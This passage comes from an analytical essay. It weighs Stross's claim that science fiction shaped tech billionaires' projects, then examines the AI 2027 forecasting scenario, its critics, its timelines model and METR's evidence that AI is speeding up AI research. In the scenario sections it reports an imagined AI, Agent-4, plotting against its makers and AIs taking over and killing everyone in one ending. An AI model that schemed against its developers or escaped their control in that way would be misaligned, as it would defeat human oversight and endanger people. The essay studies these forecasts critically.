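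This fits poorly with a line of descent from Campbell. The dates also fit poorly with Stross's claim that the billionaires are making real the stories they read in their teens, because the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, appeared in 1987, when Bezos was twenty-three.

Boucher and McAvan see Banks's Culture as an ambivalent utopia, with a secret service called Special Circumstances that does ugly things to other societies for good ends, and they think the executives read him too simply. A reader who misses the irony could learn that clever people may manipulate everyone else on the way to paradise. On this view, the novels help excuse the unemployment and upheaval that AI may bring before any age of plenty. The interpretation is ingenious, but the executives they quote praise the abundance and the kindly machines. To confirm it, Boucher and McAvan would need to find an executive who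 defends secrecy or mass redundancies with the reasoning of Special Circumstances.

They say that science fiction has had "a significant influence" on the libertarianism of the technology industry but should not be seen as "strictly determinative". They call the novels "ideological readymades", available to anyone who needs a vision or a justification. Taşkale similarly says that fiction doesn't precede or cause the projects but is part of the "scaffolding" that makes some ambitions thinkable. However, if nobody would have thought of a project without the stories, then the stories are among its causes, and if people would have thought of it anyway, the stories had little effect.

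### Musk and the Culture

Elon Musk has said enough about Banks to allow a closer test of whether science fiction shaped what he builds. He named SpaceX's drone ships after Culture starships and his family office, Excession, after one of the novels. In June 2018 he described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Three years later he told *Time* that he meant a world with "plenty for everyone", in which "you're not under anyone's thumb", as Tangermann reports in *Elon Musk Says That Politically, He's a "Utopian Anarchist"*.

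Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, points out that Banks's Culture really is a utopia, so Musk has not mistaken a warning for a plan and Blechman's joke doesn't fit. Musk's description of the Culture isn't wrong as far as it goes, but it leaves out that the Culture has no money, and therefore no billionaires. It also leaves out that AIs are in charge. Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci Fi* noted that the Culture looks a lot like the AI-run society Musk had warned about. Banks said that he would "pretty much despise American libertarianism" unless he had misunderstood it. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* quotes this remark but takes Musk's side.

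For about a week in 2018, Musk sounded as if he had absorbed Banks's politics. Gillis (2018), in *Is Elon Musk an Anarchist?*, records him favouring direct democracy and saying that socialism versus capitalism "is not even the right question". But he was in a labour dispute at the time, and his later career in Republican politics owes nothing to Banks.

Absorption looks more plausible with an older author, Isaac Asimov. Musk has cited Asimov's *Foundation* series as an influence on his work at SpaceX, and Campbell published the first of those stories in *Astounding* in 1942. This is a more direct link between Campbell and a billionaire than any Stross offers. In the series, a mathematician named Hari Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire and founds a colony to shorten the dark age that will follow. Taşkale says Musk has cast himself as Seldon and missed the books' case for institutions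 and democratic deliberation. That reading of Asimov is generous, because Seldon's plan also depends on a group of psychologists who secretly steer everyone else. A boy could reasonably have concluded from the books that a few brilliant people should manage history.

The best explanation for the Banks connection is that Musk chose fiction that suited plans he already had. He founded SpaceX in 2002 with Mars already in mind, and the drone ships got their names in 2015. Most people in the Culture live on ships and enormous artificial habitats, which is closer to Bezos's plan than to Musk's. Robinson's Mars trilogy, which Musk also recommends, is more likely to have influenced him, because it is about settling Mars and was finished in 1996, before he founded SpaceX. Musk also changes his references to suit the audience. In January 2026, at a meeting about military spaceships, he cited Star Trek,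 which also depicts a future without money, telling Pentagon leaders, "We want to make Star Trek real".

However, before Neuralink had a public name for its brain implant, Musk called the idea a "neural lace", after a device in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Scientists had worked on links between brains and computers since the 1970s, so the idea didn't come from Banks, but his novels probably helped Musk picture it.

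### Engineers, magazines and where the ideas began

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes the best historical case for absorption in *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, published in Programmable Mutter. He was responding to *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which the science writer Adam Becker traces Silicon Valley's picture of the future to the science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s. Farrell starts a few decades earlier, in the Great Depression, when Gernsback also edited a short-lived magazine called *Technocracy Review*. Technocracy was a political movement that wanted engineers to run the economy and proposed a currency based on energy. One article in the first issue depicts Technocracy as a figure with a slide rule in one hand and the other on the switch of a dynamo, telling the "babbling fools" around it to surrender the industrial machine. Farrell says that replacing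 "power" with "software" would make the passage sound like Marc Andreessen in about 2011.

Farrell identifies a specific doctrine, rule by engineers, and an editor who published both the doctrine and the fiction. But he lacks evidence that the fiction brought the doctrine to California. Engineers could come to believe they should be in charge without reading it in a story. If the culture of engineering produced both the magazines and Silicon Valley, the two would look alike even if no founder had ever read a magazine. The doctrine may also have spread by other routes. Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman, for example, belonged to the Technocracy movement in Canada, though he died when Musk was two.

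Farrell has since used a metaphor that suits selection better. In *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, Wang and Farrell (2026) write that Silicon Valley "likes to dress its ambitions" in the science fiction of the 1950s, which implies that the ambitions came first. Part of Becker's argument is similar. Tushnet (2026) writes in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* that Becker shows how claims about the far future justify spending on energy and AI now.

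Stross's critics add that many of these ideas began with scientists. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures to capture its energy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a machine might copy a human mind piece by piece. Novelists took up both ideas, and *Accelerando* draws on them in its uploaded minds and dismantled planets. A billionaire who hopes to upload his mind may have got the idea from Moravec, or from a novelist who had read him. Either way, the idea began with a roboticist, whereas Stross's argument requires it to have begun with an entertainer trying to please an audience.

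Science fiction and technology influence each other. Dyson said he found his idea in *Star Maker*, a 1937 novel by Olaf Stapledon. Doctorow told Nautilus that people who worked in technology wrote much of the science fiction he grew up with, and he considers it a mistake to treat either field as simply the source of the other.

### What AI researchers say they read

Almost everyone in this dispute argues from anecdotes about a few famous men. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, is more systematic. They interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading, combined the interviews with existing evidence, and found that literature plays a part in six areas: what researchers work on, why they choose their careers, how communities form, how researchers communicate with the public, how they think about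 ethics, and how they imagine future societies.

Researchers describe mostly mild effects. One in network technology said that *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface but had not given them their ideas. Another said that Asimov's robot stories were a key reason she wanted to work in cognitive robotics. One major British centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher there took this as a signal that she ought to read them. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, concludes that claims of direct influence are "actually very rare" and often turn out to be apocryphal. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people like to say.

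Interviews with twenty volunteers in one country can show that certain kinds of influence exist, but not how common each kind is, and Dillon says that the categories need further testing. The interviews also rely on memory, and people tend to simplify how they chose their careers. The study had no comparison group, such as chemists, who may love Asimov just as much. A researcher who picks an interface also has far less power than a billionaire who picks an industry. Still, the study gives some support to a modest form of absorption, in which a book draws a young reader towards a field and then influences their work.

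The historian Jill Lepore makes a broader claim in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. She says technology leaders read a lot of science fiction but read it badly, and that they prefer Heinlein and Asimov to Le Guin, Octavia Butler or Ted Chiang. A reading list could confirm that preference, but a taste for Asimov, a liberal Democrat, is weak evidence of libertarian politics.

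### Evidence that would separate the accounts

A dated letter, diary or school essay showing that someone read a book and then wanted something new would be better evidence of influence than an interview given after they made their fortune. Bezos left a record of this kind. In 1982, as an eighteen-year-old leaving school, he told the *Miami Herald* that he wanted to build hotels and colonies in orbit for two or three million people. He had no company to justify then, so he can't have made up his interest in space later for investors. It also came five years before the first Culture novel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls *Consider Phlebas* "very formative" and says he read it while he was writing *Theme Park*, a computer game released in 1994, sixteen years before he co-founded DeepMind. His is the best case for influence among Banks's admirers, although it rests on his own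 recollection.

Arbitrary details also help show influence. To work out which manuscript a scribe copied, scholars look for shared mistakes, because two scribes can easily get the same word right independently. Similarly, two people can think of a Mars colony separately, but nobody arrives at the names "neural lace" or "metaverse" by engineering. Musk told investors to expect a Tesla truck that looked "like cyberpunk Blade Runner", and the Cybertruck's odd shape is good evidence that he meant it. Such evidence is plentiful for names and styling, but much scarcer for decisions to start a company or oppose a regulation.

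To learn whether science fiction shaped founders' politics, researchers could compare founders who grew up on it with equally rich founders who didn't, and see whether the two groups fund different projects or hold different views. If the groups look the same, the books probably made little difference. If they differ, the books may have changed their readers, or they may have attracted people who already leaned that way. To tell which, researchers would also want to study readers who came to the books by accident, for instance because a translation reached one country ten years before another. It would be simpler to test whether a founder misread a book, for example by asking Zuckerberg what he thinks *Snow Crash* is about.

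Personal papers can reveal more about a person's influences than interviews. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to study how literature influenced his life and work. Nobody can yet do the same for Musk or Bezos. Their papers are not publicly available, and they are usually promoting something when they discuss books in public.

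## What the critique means for AI scenarios

Stross spoke in Stuttgart seventeen months before AI 2027 appeared, so it is mostly other people who have applied his kind of argument to AI scenarios. An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI might develop, meant to help with forecasting or policy. Such scenarios are an obvious target because they are stories about superintelligence that their writers want governments to take seriously.

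### AI 2027 and its sequel

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (2025) with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material "in an engaging style". The story follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that builds AIs to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster with Agent-1 than it would without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. By September, Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed, and superintelligence soon follows.

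The story splits into two endings after somebody leaks that Agent-4 is plotting against its makers. In the "race" ending, the company continues because it fears China, and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it uses its lead to build more transparent systems, and people survive and live in great abundance under American dominance. Five research supplements accompany the story, including one on when AI will automate coding and one on how fast AI will progress after that.

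The same group published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* describes the group's "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction, so the test is whether governments could carry it out.

### Fan fiction and thrillers

In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025), Emily Bender comes closest to applying Stross's argument. Fan fiction borrows another author's world, and its readers already know the rules, so the writer can skip the explanations. Bender thinks AI 2027 borrows its world from Bostrom and other believers in TESCREAL. She objects that it is "disguised" as serious policy advice and aimed at policymakers, not that it is fan fiction. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she makes the same complaint about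 the whole field, saying that people who talk earnestly about thinking machines rely on their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

This explains well how readers can miss a gap in an argument. A reader who already assumes that a clever enough machine will seek power won't ask why Agent-4 does. But Bender doesn't say which borrowed premise is false, and much of the scenario, including its figures for revenue, computing power and test scores, borrows nothing from Bostrom.

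In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI 2027 uses narrative technique in place of forecasting. For example, at the point where a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the story moves to the White House, where the president has seen a briefing. In the story, Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies produce training data day and night. Marcus replies that this works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to produce similarly reliable data about the course of a war or the effects of a tariff.

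He also recalls the "Linda" experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading a description of Linda, an outspoken former student activist, most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Adding details to a story can make it easier to believe even though it makes the story less likely to be true.

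Marcus then supposes that the race ending needs eight separate developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives a total probability of 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He admits that he treats the eight as independent for simplicity, but the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. In the story, each AI helps to build the next. If the first development had a 5% chance and each of the others had a 70% chance once the one before it had happened, the total would be 0.05 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.4%, which is still small but a hundred million times larger than Marcus's figure. Even if the exact plot is very unlikely, the general danger may not be, because there may be many other routes to the same end.

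Marcus thought it unlikely that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and he expected systems like Agent-1 to remain demonstrations for years. But AI companies were using such systems every day within about a year. His point about tasks that computers can't check has held up better.

Whether or not the forecast is right, he also worries that a warning against the race may speed it up, because stories of imminent superintelligence frighten hawks in Washington and Beijing and help AI companies raise money. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick takes the danger of AI catastrophe seriously, but in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) he calls science fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't point to realistic changes in policy. *AI 2040* is partly an attempt to propose such changes.

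### The model behind the story

The most damaging criticism of AI 2027 has nothing to do with fiction. It came from a computational physicist who read the code of the timelines model. That model uses "time horizons": an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The team started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. On one of the two main curves, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight, every doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

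4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. When another reader changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A curve like this might serve as an approximation over a short period, but the team gave little evidence for choosing it. The team also treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers in the model mattered more.

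Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of it and changed the model. By August 2026, the team saw "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on time horizons and preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

Bender uses the resemblance to fiction to dismiss AI 2027. Another reader, in 2026, made better use of it. He read the scenario as hard science fiction, the kind that takes a premise literally and works out what follows, to find the plot's underlying assumptions so that they could be examined. The slowdown ending depends on the makers of a superintelligence managing to align it with their wishes. The story omits the possibility that this can't be done, and there is a literary reason for the omission. If alignment were impossible, the only outcomes would be to build the machine and die or not to build it, which leaves very little plot.

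### Why forecasters write stories

Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew they were writing a story, and *AI 2027* explains why they chose that form. Working through the whole sequence made the team notice questions and connections they had missed. Claims about the future are often too vague to be wrong, and making concrete predictions lets other people judge years later who was right. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than a hundred people and offered prizes for rival scenarios.

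In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts the lesson of the Linda experiment. He says a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis can be worth spelling out even when it is unlikely. This defends the method fairly well, but the title less so. When the team published, 2027 was its most likely single year for AGI, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2025, long after the title had become famous, they added a note to prevent misunderstandings.

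Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record. In August 2021, before ChatGPT's release, he wrote a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. He got many other things wrong, and forecasters get more attention after a success, but few novelists have ever invited readers to check their predictions in this way.

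### How the predictions have done

The AI Futures Project has graded itself twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The team averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A simple average would have given 75%. The team also admitted that a graph it had published with the scenario contained an error.

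The latest full grading came in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. These are some of the results from the two gradings:

| Prediction | Outcome, in the team's judgement |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
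| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months ahead of its American rivals |
| Best Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months by one index, which may understate the gap |
| China merges its AI research into one state-led effort in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

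The team also judged that the real companies were less secure than OpenBrain. It said its biggest error was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI, though it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

Measuring the scenario's accuracy as a percentage of its predicted pace assumes that events are following the predicted course, only more slowly. That assumption fits test scores and revenue better than politics, where the scenario has been less accurate. Both endings depend on politics, because they diverge at a decision that OpenBrain and the American government make under pressure from China. The team says that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends and are much better grounded than what follows. The scenario's accuracy so far is therefore weak evidence about whether either ending is likely.

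The AI 2027 team also graded its own predictions. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone with no connection to the team, lists the evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its status. It is a useful second opinion, but it is calibrated partly against the team's grades.

### From "this resembles fiction" to "this is false"

Even if Bender is right that AI 2027 takes its world from Bostrom, and Stross is right that this world comes from writers who were trying to earn a living, it doesn't follow that the scenario is wrong. Rejecting it because of its origins would be the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea for the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure anyway because they have tested it.

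The origin of a belief matters when there is no other evidence. Suppose someone believes superintelligence is coming only because many clever people in California do, and then learns that they all took the idea from the same few novels. He should no longer be persuaded by how many of them believe it, but he has no new reason to think the claim is false. Stross's history can't show more than this, even if every detail of it is correct.

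Resemblance to fiction would also be evidence against a forecast if false forecasts resembled fiction much more often than true ones. But accurate forecasts of video calls or pocket computers would have resembled fiction too. Stories of extinction or paradise spread further than stories of mixed outcomes, which is probably a reason to discount dramatic scenarios slightly, but the effect is much too small to settle whether they are true.

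Yudkowsky, the rationalists' founder, gave a similar warning in 2007 in "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He complained that people discussing AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though they were records of real events. A storyteller must choose one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster must spread probability over many outcomes. Even people who know that a film is invented may start their forecasts from it and adjust too little.

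Stross's warning against taking science fiction as a guide applies to AI 2027, since readers will remember Agent-4 long after they have forgotten the probability curves in the supplements. It applies equally to people who reject a danger because it sounds like *The Terminator*, as they are also using a film to judge what is likely. The people Stross was criticising were already familiar with this idea, although Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from Stross about AI.

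### What has happened since 2023

There is now direct evidence to weigh against Stross's dismissal of the AI safety agenda and his 2011 prediction that no take-off would happen. It concerns the first step in the argument for a take-off, the claim that AI speeds up AI research.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

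The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

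Even so, Stross's position is weaker than it was in 2023. The idea that machines will help to build better machines may have come from pulp magazines, but investigators can now look for evidence of this in a company's records, and they seem to have found its early stages. They did not find a superintelligence or a machine that had escaped control. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

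The AI 2027 team reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling when compounded (2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.74). They calculate that, on this one measure, the world was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Their alarm may be justified, but a model that gave such a low probability to what happened is a weak basis for a new date, and they say they don't yet know why it failed.

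Other researchers accept that AI is advancing quickly but draw a different conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued against treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want to study the prospects of recursive self-improvement. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than any lack of ability in the machines. They reject as "technological determinism" the view that a superintelligence would remove those limits. This objection to AI 2027 is more useful than one about where its ideas came from, because it identifies a possible error in the scenario's account of how quickly factories, armies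 and governments would change once the AI existed.

The dispute about the AI itself has also become narrower. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagreed about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this version of recursive self-improvement, AIs make such good use of a fixed stock of computers that they fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They didn't need to ask where the idea came from to debate its likelihood, and they agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

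### Questions for a scenario

Stross's critique is more useful for raising questions about AI scenarios than for judging them. The "Coding Automation" step in AI 2027, set in early 2026, is a good test case for those questions because there is now evidence about it.

Without its characters, the step is a claim that a leading company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The team estimated that algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and computing power for the rest, so overall progress would be about 25% faster. This claim is much less dramatic than the chapter around it and much easier to check.

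Readers who know science fiction are most likely to accept, only because of that familiarity, the premise that faster coding means faster research. In the genre, a brilliant machine simply invents things, while real researchers wait for experiments to finish and compete for computers. The scenario allows for this by including the time that experiments take. Its team later made the same point about a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, saying that the gain for research as a whole would be much lower.

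AI companies gain if people believe in self-improving AI, since investors pay for it, and the most impressive speed-up figures come from surveys of the companies' own employees. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average speed-up of about four times in coding. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The companies' motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want outside measurements, but not to assume that the true speed-up is zero.

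A finding that AI made little difference to research by early 2026 would have counted heavily against the step. An earlier METR trial had pointed that way, with experienced programmers taking longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues consider an AI speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, just under the 1.25 that the story implies for a few months before. If that figure and METR's central estimate for the autumn are about right, the speed-up reached the story's level slightly late and then exceeded it. If the low end of METR's range is right, it had still not reached that level by the autumn.

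The next step needs its own evidence. Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress partly by learning from data that other AIs produce. At Anthropic, METR mostly measured performance on tasks with clear answers. Marcus asked in 2025 whether the same methods work where nobody can check the answer, and that question is still open.
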